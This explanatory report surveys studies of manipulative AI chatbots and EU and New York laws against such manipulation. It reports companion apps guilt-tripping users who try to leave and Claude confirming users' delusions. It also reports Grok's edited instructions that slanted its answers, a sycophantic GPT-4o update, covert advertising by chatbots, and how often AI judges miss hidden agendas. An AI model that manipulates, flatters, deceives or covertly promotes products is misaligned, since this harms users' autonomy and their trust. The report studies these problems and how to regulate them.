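| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Is surprised that the user is leaving so soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
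| Begs the user to stay because it exists only for them | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies delayed people, though by less than a minute and a half on average. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Comparing these replies with a neutral goodbye probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation itself, because a neutral goodbye needs no answer and a friendly question might also have kept people talking.

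Participants stayed out of curiosity or to reply in anger, and many stayed to be polite. Guilt did not explain any of the delay in leaving, which counts against the common view that users stay because they think the chatbot would be unhappy without them. But participants had spent only 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot, and guilt may take longer to develop.

The hint kept people longest and did not increase their desire to leave the app, although they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. This weakens the case for relying on competition to solve the problem. Companies that lose customers over needy or threatening chatbots have a reason to fix them, but no such reason to remove the hint.

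De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether anyone designed these replies. A developer might have instructed the model to give them, or training might have produced them. On Character.ai, which offers millions of user-created characters, some may also come from whoever wrote the character. The companies could still find and remove these replies, since three outside researchers found them. Apart from lawsuits over much graver harm, users have little means of objecting except closing the app.

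### What Claude's users ask for

An audit with a simulated user shows what a chatbot writes but not what people do with it. Providers, however, have records of real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had AI models read and classify the conversations.

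Researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*, and rated each of the three risks as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe risks to beliefs, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to values and actions were rarer.

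The risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health. In software development, which made up about 40% of all use, the figure was below 1%.

In the worst cases, Claude told users they were right to believe that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them, and treated technical glitches as proof. Other users asked Claude for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them unchanged and asked what to write next. Some later regretted this and wrote "it wasn't me".

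The users asked for agreement or instructions, and the chatbot supplied them, seldom inventing facts. Most of this does not look like a company steering people towards its own goals. Klenk could still call some of the replies manipulative, because a chatbot that confirms whatever a user suspects is indifferent to whether there are reasons to suspect it.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had taken an action that did not fit their values. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers could see only one conversation at a time, and users who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. However, there was no comparison group, so a man who tells Claude that he is being stalked may have been just as certain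 beforehand.

User complaints are a poor way to discover this kind of harm. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risks, which helps explain why training on feedback can reward flattery. They also gave higher ratings when they had adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when people had made judgments or taken actions that did not fit their values, which they often regretted.

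These ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations. In that set, risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. The researchers do not attribute the increase to the models alone, because it took several months and the people who send ratings may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

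If a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day had the same rate of severe risk to beliefs as Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would carry that risk. It is unknown whether other chatbots have the same rate. Anthropic published its classification instructions, so other providers could repeat the study on their own records. Outsiders cannot repeat it or check Anthropic's count against the conversations.

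### X's feed and political opinions

Experiments on the social network X include a comparison group, which Anthropic's study lacks. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of two feeds and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X's algorithm chose and ordered the posts in one feed, while the other showed posts from accounts the person followed, newest first. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

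About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Among them, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime. They became 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties and feelings towards the other party did not change.

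Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people who see the algorithmic feed start to follow conservative activists and keep seeing their posts after switching the algorithm off. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. If the first explanation is right, an option to turn off the algorithm would do little for people who have already used the algorithmic feed for years.

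These shifts are much larger than the half percentage point in Benn and Lazar's argument about elections. But they are shifts in opinion, not votes, and the effect of switching the algorithm on was estimated from only 1,206 people. That effect also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' opinions hardly changing.

The experiment does not show that anyone at X wanted this result. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had almost five times as many likes, so a formula that simply favoured popular posts might have produced this difference. Earlier research found that the algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.

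A ten-day experiment in 2024 with 1,256 American X users shows more clearly what someone could do on purpose. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that rearranged users' feeds as they opened X. An AI model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, and the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs up or down.

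After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Yet 74% of participants reported that the extension had not affected their experience of X at all. The last survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the study did not measure how long the changes lasted.

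Neither team needed X's permission, which makes feeds easier to investigate than private chatbot conversations, although X can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone. Users have no comparable way to contest the ranking of particular posts, and most of those whose feeds were rearranged had not noticed any change.

### Grok's changing instructions

Musk's company xAI runs a chatbot called Grok on X, where many of its answers are public. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI's head of engineering confirmed the change, which an employee had made, according to techyes' *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump 'spread misinformation'*.

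On 14 May, someone edited Grok's instructions again, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the edit had broken its rules and bypassed its review process, but did not say who was responsible, Neowin reported. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

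Publishing the instructions did not prevent the next incident. In early July, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI blamed an update that accidentally restored outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending people (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). If so, someone who had read only the current instructions might not have foreseen the problem.

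X's users spotted these posts quickly, and xAI thanked them in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). According to Maginative, Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted the country's president, and remarks about Polish politicians came to the attention of the European Commission. Far fewer people would have seen a small slant in private answers than saw these public, outrageous ones.

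One of Grok's less dramatic changes is better evidence of an owner's power. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and promised to fix the answer by morning. Grok's new answer was low birth rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Because the promise came before the change, there is less doubt about who wanted it than there is for the July instructions. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was behind those instructions.

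To measure the overall effect, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the different sets of instructions xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on the economy and government. About a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025).

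Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so he presumably did not want the leftward answers. In Chin and colleagues' terms, he had a great deal of influence over Grok but incomplete control, because he could not reliably get the political slant he wanted. Users had no say in the slant in either direction.

The newspaper could run this test because it had the old instructions. Changes to the model itself are harder to trace. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. The newer version was more willing to give conservative users an answer about abortion. It was also the only system in the audit whose answers on gun control matched the position on abortion that a user had revealed earlier. The audit cannot establish whether xAI intended either result, and it notes that nobody can repeat the comparison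 because Grok 3 is no longer available.

xAI's model also writes an encyclopedia, Grokipedia. When Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor signed a ban on most abortions in 2019, it does so neutrally. Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". On Wikipedia, a reader who objects to a sentence can change it and argue with other editors. Grokipedia accepts suggestions, but nobody has reviewed them since about April 2026, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026).

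### OpenAI's flattering update and its advertisements

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. The updated model had endorsed plainly harmful ideas, such as hugging a cactus (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026, *Unknown Unknowns*). ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of weekly users, so a single company's decision could reach more people than any of the experiments described so far. OpenAI also decided alone when to reverse it. Nothing suggests that the company intended the model to endorse harmful ideas, and the update was probably a failure of training and testing.

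Users noticed the flattery because it was absurd, and they posted examples. They are much less likely to notice that a chatbot has become more convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues needed a controlled experiment to show that earlier updates had made the same model more persuasive. The incident is therefore reassuring only about blatant faults.

OpenAI itself announced advertising in ChatGPT. Users can recognise and ignore a labelled advertisement, but they can't check that the answer above it is unaffected by advertising. A competitor whose product the answer leaves out can't check this either.

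Other companies have been less open. Srivastav and colleagues cite a 2023 report on mental health apps whose deployers instructed the chatbot to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising. The users who most needed to contest this decision did not know about it. A single report like this shows that covert promotion happens, but not how common it is, because journalists find the cases that someone leaks or that happen to look odd.

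### Looking for a hidden agenda from outside

Srivastav and colleagues tested how well AI models can find hidden agendas by reading a chatbot's answers. They defined ten kinds of agenda, including false claims of expertise, covert product promotion and emotional manipulation. They instructed two small models to write 4,000 replies, about half of which contained one of these behaviours. Larger models judged the replies.

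When the researchers described the behaviour to look for, GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, wrongly flagged 10% of harmless replies and missed 12% of manipulative ones. When they asked only whether the reply was manipulative in some way, it wrongly flagged 19% and missed 20%. The vaguer question is closer to an auditor's real task, since a company with a hidden agenda will not describe it to the auditor.

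When manipulation is rare, a detector that wrongly flags 19% of harmless replies produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an auditor uses GPT-4.1 to check 100,000 replies, of which 1,000 are manipulative. It would catch 80% of the manipulative replies (800) but also flag 19% of the 99,000 harmless ones (18,810). Only about 4% of the 19,610 flagged replies would be manipulative, and a person spending five minutes on each would need more than 1,600 hours to check them all.

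The table repeats this calculation for other judges, using their average error rates when they did not know what to look for.

| Judge | Manipulative replies caught | Manipulative replies missed | False alarms | Share of flagged replies that are manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 480 | 520 | 2,970 | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 730 | 270 | 9,900 | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 800 | 200 | 18,810 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 980 | 20 | 65,340 | 1.5% |

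Claude Opus 4 misses almost no manipulation but flags two thirds of all replies. OpenAI's o3 raises far fewer false alarms but misses more than half of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 flags almost one in five harmless replies, and would have to flag fewer than one in 120 for half of its alerts to be correct.

Stronger models may eventually manage this, and models from late 2026 are well ahead of those in the table. Progress so far is not very encouraging, though. GPT-5.4 raised about half as many false alarms as GPT-4.1 but missed more of the manipulation. The test was also easier than real auditing, because the manipulation was obvious and contained in one reply.

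The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's study. If its classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe risk to beliefs, about two thirds of the severe cases it counted would be false. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this does not rule out that error rate. They warn against treating their rates as precise. The descriptions of what happened in the worst conversations are more reliable than the count.

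Srivastav and colleagues also looked for the ten behaviours in publicly available models and found all of them. The ten include excessive caution and insecure computer code, which don't require an agenda, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. One of their examples of commercial manipulation is a very small model's garbled remark about "Cheapskate Chevrolet", which looks more like a mistake than an advertisement.

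An auditor who suspects a particular agenda can look for it by comparing many answers, which largely avoids the problem of judging each one. Wu and colleagues counted how often each model recommended the sponsored airline, so they did not have to decide whether any single recommendation was manipulative. The New York Times took a similar approach with its political questions, as did the study of farewells to companion apps.

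This method works only if the auditor thinks of the right question. If an agenda appears only with certain users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, the auditor would miss it unless they thought to imitate those users. Even when everyone can see a pattern, they can't tell from the pattern alone whether an owner ordered it, an engineer made a mistake or the training data contained it. An investigator would need the company's instructions, training records and internal messages to find out.

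## European bans on manipulation

EU law does not always require manipulation to be planned, so an investigator who cannot establish who planned it may still have a case. The AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and the Digital Services Act bans manipulative interfaces on online platforms. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would ban such interfaces for every business that deals with consumers.

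These laws would treat the following case quite differently. A 45-year-old woman whose husband died last year pays €15 a month for a companion app and talks to the same character every evening. She opens the app to cancel because she wants to spend more evenings with her sister. The character writes that it will be lost without her. She replies that she has decided, but it asks her twice more to stay, and the cancellation button stays inactive until she finishes the conversation. She gives up and pays for another eight months, a total of €120.

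### The AI Act, condition by condition

The manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025, when the Commission also published guidelines on it. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that amendments from the European Parliament extended the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques and to unintended distortion of behaviour.

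A regulator has to prove every condition of the ban. The easiest to prove is that somebody has put an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it. Providers and deployers are both responsible, so the app's owner would still be responsible if it rented its language model from another company.

The system must also use a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. A subliminal technique might flash an image too briefly for viewers to notice. According to the guidelines, a purposefully manipulative technique exploits cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a situation that makes people easier to influence. A deceptive one subverts a person's free choice in a way she does not notice or cannot resist. A chatbot that merely gets facts wrong does not break the rule if its provider has warned users that this can happen.

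The character's pleas exploit the widow's attachment, so they look like a manipulative technique. She may see what they are for, but the Act's preamble extends the ban to people who recognise a technique and still cannot resist it. The company might answer that its character only appeals to her feelings, which the guidelines permit as long as the system is transparent and gives accurate information. That defence is weaker because the character asked more than once and the button did not work. The character's claim that it will be lost without her is also hard to defend as accurate, since the character is a program.

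The technique must also have the objective or effect of *materially distorting* behaviour, which means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. EU consumer law has a similar test, based on whether a practice is likely to influence an average consumer, but the Future of Privacy Forum doubts that the average consumer is a useful guide when a system adapts its messages to one person.

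The widow had already opened the app to cancel, which is good evidence that she would otherwise have done so. For customers in general, the company's records could provide better evidence. Suppose 80 in 100 people who reach a plain cancellation page cancel, but only 50 do when a character pleads with them. The pleading then keeps about 30 customers in every 100, though nobody can tell which 30. The ban also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, so a regulator could probably rely on such figures. The farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues would be weaker evidence, because staying in a conversation for another minute is very different from keeping a subscription.

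The widow's case probably fails the harm requirement. The distorted behaviour must cause *significant harm*, or be reasonably likely to, and this harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, its scale, how it builds up, and how vulnerable the people affected are. Losing €120 is unlikely to qualify unless she is very poor. Eight more months of evenings with the app instead of her sister may have harmed her more, but a regulator would need evidence that she was worse off than if she had cancelled. If the company did the same to 100,000 customers, it would collect €12 million. Even that total might not qualify, because the Future of Privacy Forum reads the Commission's guidelines as requiring a significant effect on individuals in each case.

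The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the changed behaviour, and between that behaviour and the harm. A company can reduce its risk by giving users real controls, complying with other laws and following industry standards.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, and a regulator does not have to prove that the system used any particular technique. The ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. One of the Commission's examples, which is close to the widow's case, is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits people with cognitive disabilities to make them buy expensive medical products. Grief and loneliness do not count, so the widow would have to rely on the manipulation ban. Even if she were 85, a regulator using Article 5(1)(b) would still have to prove material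 distortion and significant harm.

### Manipulative on purpose or by accident

The phrase "purposefully manipulative" seems to require a purpose, while "objective or effect" seems to make one unnecessary. One way to reconcile them is to require that the technique be chosen on purpose, but not that its result be intended. A company that deliberately had its characters plead with departing customers would then break the rule even if it believed that staying was good for them. A company whose model learned in training to plead would not break it, because nobody chose the technique. Williams and colleagues showed that training on users' approval can produce manipulation in this way.

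The Commission reads the ban more broadly. Under its guidelines, the ban can apply when a system manipulates people even if its provider or deployer didn't intend harm, unless the result was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. This is close to a negligence rule, under which a company is responsible for problems it should have foreseen and fixed. Such a rule suits companion apps well, because a company can test for manipulative farewells, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

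It suits the penalty less well, because breaches of Article 5 carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A judge may want clearer evidence of fault before upholding a fine of that size, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The company's lawyers would argue that "purposefully" must mean something. Klenk's focus on how someone chooses a method suggests an answer. If the company kept a plea because it prevented the most cancellations, the plea had a purpose even if no employee wrote it.

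### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban has no harm threshold. The article names several practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines, including making a service harder to cancel than to join, which describes the inactive button well.

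Yet Article 25 would probably not help the widow. It covers online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for their users and distribute it to the public, as X does. An app that only holds private conversations does not distribute them to the public. Character.ai, where users create characters for others to talk to, is more likely to count as a platform. Even if it does, Article 25 excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law, and pressing a consumer to keep a paid plan is a commercial practice. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this gap as deliberate.

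Her best claim under current law is therefore probably under the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It bans aggressive practices, and the factors for identifying them include whether a trader knowingly exploited a serious misfortune and whether it put up burdensome barriers to ending a contract. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) accepts that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already. But she points out that such design has kept spreading, and that making regulators prove unfairness through complex legal assessments has achieved little.

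Overlapping laws also cause trouble for companies. The law firm Goodwin (2025) lists the different words that EU laws use for dark patterns, including "coerce", "deceive", "manipulate", "subvert" and "materially distort". It warns that authorities could pursue the same design under several laws at once.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 member states. Its Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface. A regulator would not have to prove intent or significant harm, or show that a customer had actually changed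 her mind.

An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that it has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns, such as creating an impression of scarcity and presenting refusal as the wrong choice. Domínguez de Olazábal also mentions repeatedly trying to make people reverse their decisions and deliberately making it complicated to refuse.

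The Commission could add dark patterns to this blacklist without a new law. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) supports giving it this power and argues that the power should cover the whole list, because unfair practices also develop offline. But under the EU treaties, only the Parliament and the Council can decide the essential elements of a law, and according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute is likely over whether an outright ban is one of them.

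Under this proposal, the widow would have a strong case because the character repeatedly tried to reverse her decision and the app made it hard to refuse. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), subscribers would also get a termination button and a right to cancel online in a few clicks. Article 29 would ban designs that undermine these protections.

A subtler company might leave the button alone and have the character tell her, the evening before each renewal, how much their talks mean to it. None of the blacklisted practices above clearly matches this, so a regulator would probably have to use the general ban in Article 10. It would have to argue that a character's words are part of an "online interface", as a button is. If that failed, it could still call the message an aggressive practice, since the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) carries over the directive's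 rules on those.

The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. When a practice targets vulnerable people, authorities can judge it by its effect on them instead of on the average consumer. The proposal replaces the 2005 directive's list of infirmity, age and credulity with disability, age, credulity and "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues value the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". She argues that money worries, exhaustion or loneliness may change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies infer such weaknesses and adapt to them.

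Her criticism seems right. Bereavement would probably meet the new test, but ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough, even though an app with a year of recorded evening conversations may be able to detect exactly when its user feels loneliest.

The rules on advertising have a similar gap. A platform could not use profiling to show the teenager who feels worthless a skin cream advertisement if it knew with reasonable certainty that she was a minor, but it would not have to collect extra data to find out. For adults, the ban covers only profiling based on sensitive data, such as health data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, but the legal article on such advertising does not contain one.

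The proposal would treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, even when the user buys nothing. Consumer law could therefore cover companion chatbots that make users feel guilty about ending a conversation. Companies would have to offer an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but decided against it, partly because it feared disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Yet in its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal expects the switches to become as tiresome as cookie banners. Companion apps pose a more serious problem, because users would have to switch off part of something they are attached to, perhaps despite messages from the chatbot urging them not to.

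The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU. In cross-border cases, the maximum national fine would have to be at least 4% of annual turnover in the countries concerned. Suppose the app's owner turns over €200 million a year worldwide, including €20 million in those countries. The Commission could fine it up to €12 million, while the national maximum could be as low as €800,000.

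The proposal is not yet law and is now before the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) write in *Digitalregeln* that the rules should be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. The Commission estimates that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion a year in losses to consumers, including lost time.

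Lawmakers still have to settle how the proposal fits with the Digital Services Act. Busch and colleagues report that the Digital Services Act is supposed to take priority over the new act where the two overlap. But Article 25 of the Digital Services Act gives priority to the 2005 directive, and the proposal would turn references to that directive into references to the new act. Read literally, each law could give priority to the other. Clearer wording would solve this, but without it a platform's lawyers could easily argue that neither law applies.

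### Agents that buy things

The Commission also proposes rules for AI agents that conclude contracts on a consumer's behalf. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by two lawyers at William Fry, explains that Article 26 would cover both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only those that meet criteria she sets, or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose the conflict and ask her to confirm the contract, whichever setting she had chosen.

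This rule would reveal the sponsor in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, where an agent favoured a product through the questions it asked. It might not undo the influence, since labels made no reliable difference in the bookshop experiment. Confirming a purchase takes more thought than reading a label, but by then the agent has already chosen which products to consider. The rule may work better by changing the provider's incentives, because an agent that earns commissions would have to keep interrupting its user, while one funded by subscriptions could act without asking.

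Article 26 covers agents clearly enough, but its limits are less clear. It applies to software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts. It would not cover the chatbot that recommends the $210 vacuum cleaner if that chatbot could only give advice and not place the order. Article 10 might then apply, but there is the same doubt about whether a chatbot's words are part of an interface. Article 26 also excludes financial services, although Akbulut and colleagues found the chatbot's largest advantage over written cards in finance. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they use AI agents.

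### Legal and philosophical tests compared

The table sets the legal tests beside the philosophical definitions. For the two articles of the AI Act, it follows the Commission's guidelines.

| Test | Must the influence be hidden? | Must someone intend it? | Must it do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation ban | No, if the person cannot resist it | No, though "purposefully" leaves room for dispute | Yes, significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it |
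| AI Act, vulnerability ban | No | No | Yes, significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No | No | No |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | No | No | No |
| Susser and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Klenk | No | No, an aim or function is enough | No |
| Noggle (2025) | No | No | No, but it must induce a mistake |
| Sunstein | No | Unclear | No |
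| Tarsney | No | No | Only a choice that the person would regard as worse |

European lawmakers have largely accepted that manipulation can be done openly. Under the AI Act, a company can still cite openness as evidence that its system used only lawful persuasion.

The AI Act is closest to Tarsney's definition. Both compare what a person chose with what she would have chosen without the influence, and both also need a reason to think the change was bad. Tarsney asks what she would endorse if she were well informed, while the AI Act requires significant harm. Both would therefore probably allow an AI system to use the friend's manipulative tactic that stops a woman from returning to an abusive partner.

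None of these laws forbids merely having the power to manipulate, which is what troubles republicans such as Pettit. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) comes closer to their view. It proposes banning any design that sacrifices people's autonomy by building a company's commercial interests into the way they use its service. This would address the underlying problem, but courts would struggle to apply it because nearly every business designs its products partly to serve its own interests.

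### Is the harm threshold too high?

People who object to manipulation mainly because it undermines reasoning will think the harm threshold makes the AI Act's ban largely ineffective. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the threshold high and some of the conditions highly subjective. The persuasive chatbots in the bookshop experiment would probably be lawful under Article 5, because they did not clearly leave readers worse off. The threshold also favours companies that harm many people slightly over those that harm a few people severely.

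One argument for requiring evidence of harm is that ordinary persuasion must stay lawful. Charities use sad photographs, and health campaigns frighten smokers. Few people would want to ban the music service described in the Commission's guidelines, which detects listeners' moods and recommends songs to match while avoiding too much depressing music. If every influence that exploits an emotion were illegal, regulators would have to choose which ones to pursue, and might choose those they disliked. They could not rely on experts to identify manipulation, since researchers and AI classifiers often disagree about which messages are manipulative. Evidence of harm gives a court something firmer to examine.

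The reply is convincing for commercial influence, as long as consumer law covers the lesser harms. A regulator that cannot prove significant harm to the widow can still act against the inactive button, and the Digital Fairness Act would make this easier. But consumer law applies only to dealings between traders and consumers. A chatbot that quietly favours one party when asked about an election may not be selling anything, and a voter who changes her mind has not obviously suffered significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that political targeting can significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm. Very large platforms must assess risks to elections, but this protects voters much less than a ban would.

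Benn and Lazar's example of an AI system that shifts every voter by half a percentage point could therefore fall outside all three laws, even if it decided the election. Lowering the threshold for political influence would close this gap, but it would also let a government penalise a chatbot's provider because the chatbot persuaded people to vote against that government.

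## Companion-chatbot laws and lawsuits

A legislature that can't define manipulation can instead list things that a chatbot may not do. New York did this in S9051B, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law never mentions manipulation. It restricts twelve chatbot features for users under 18, and the state does not have to prove that a company meant to influence a child or that the child was harmed.

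Suppose a fifteen-year-old in New York says goodnight to a companion chatbot, and it replies that it will be miserable all evening without her. Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator would need evidence that such replies distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Under New York's bill S9051B, the reply itself would provide most of the evidence needed, because it suggests that the program has human emotions and makes an emotional appeal. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the bill sponsor's memorandum describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them.

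### The twelve features

No court has applied the law yet, so the right-hand column is only a reading of its wording.

| What the chatbot may not do with a minor | Could a transcript prove it? |
|---|---|
| Suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions | Yes |
| State or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority | Usually |
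| Present opinions or emotional appeals as its own, even if the user asks for them | Usually |
| Flatter the user or be sycophantic | Only in clear cases, since the law defines neither term |
| Raise the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response | Usually |
| Use health or personal information that the user gave over 12 hours ago or in an earlier session | Yes, with the earlier transcripts |
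| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Yes |
| Simulate companionship or deceive minors in other ways that the attorney general lists in regulations | Depends on the regulation |
| Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Usually |
| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from suitable adults | Usually |
| Optimise engagement in a way that overrides its safety guardrails | Probably not without company records |
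| Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material | Yes |

Most of these can be checked by reading what the chatbot wrote, which is a large improvement over a general ban like the AI Act's.

The list also catches harmless behaviour. A history app that answers a pupil's questions in the voice of Cleopatra suggests that it is a human character. If a pupil asks what the chatbot thinks of her essay, it may not frame its answer as its own opinion. "The second paragraph gives no evidence" would probably be lawful, but "I think the second paragraph is weak" might not be, and it is hard to see how that difference in wording protects her.

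The rule on memory has more serious side effects. Brinsa cites a Future of Privacy Forum example in which a child tells a chatbot she has a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may be barred from using what she told it to warn her. The same wording appears to apply to a child who wrote the day before that he wanted to die, even though earlier messages matter most for a user like him.

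### Who is covered, and how old they are

The law applies to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it covers ChatGPT as well as companion apps such as Replika. The duty falls on the operator, meaning whoever provides the system to the user. A company that offers another company's model under its own name is therefore responsible for what the model writes.

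A customer service chatbot is exempt if it cannot discuss other topics. The shop's chatbot in the vacuum cleaner example would be exempt if it could discuss only the shop's goods, but not if it could also chat with a teenager about her exams.

An operator may provide the restricted features only if the user is not a "covered minor" and it has used an approved method to establish this, so every user in New York must get the version without those features until they pass an age check. This seems to conflict with the definition of a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, which suggests that a company could avoid the law by not asking. The two rules are consistent if the actual-knowledge standard is read as protecting a company whose check a teenager has fooled.

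An operator cannot accept a ticked box as proof that a user is an adult, though it may believe a user who says she is a minor. Until the state's detailed regulations apply, operators must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that needs no government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information immediately after the check unless another legal rule requires them to keep it.

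### Enforcement by the attorney general

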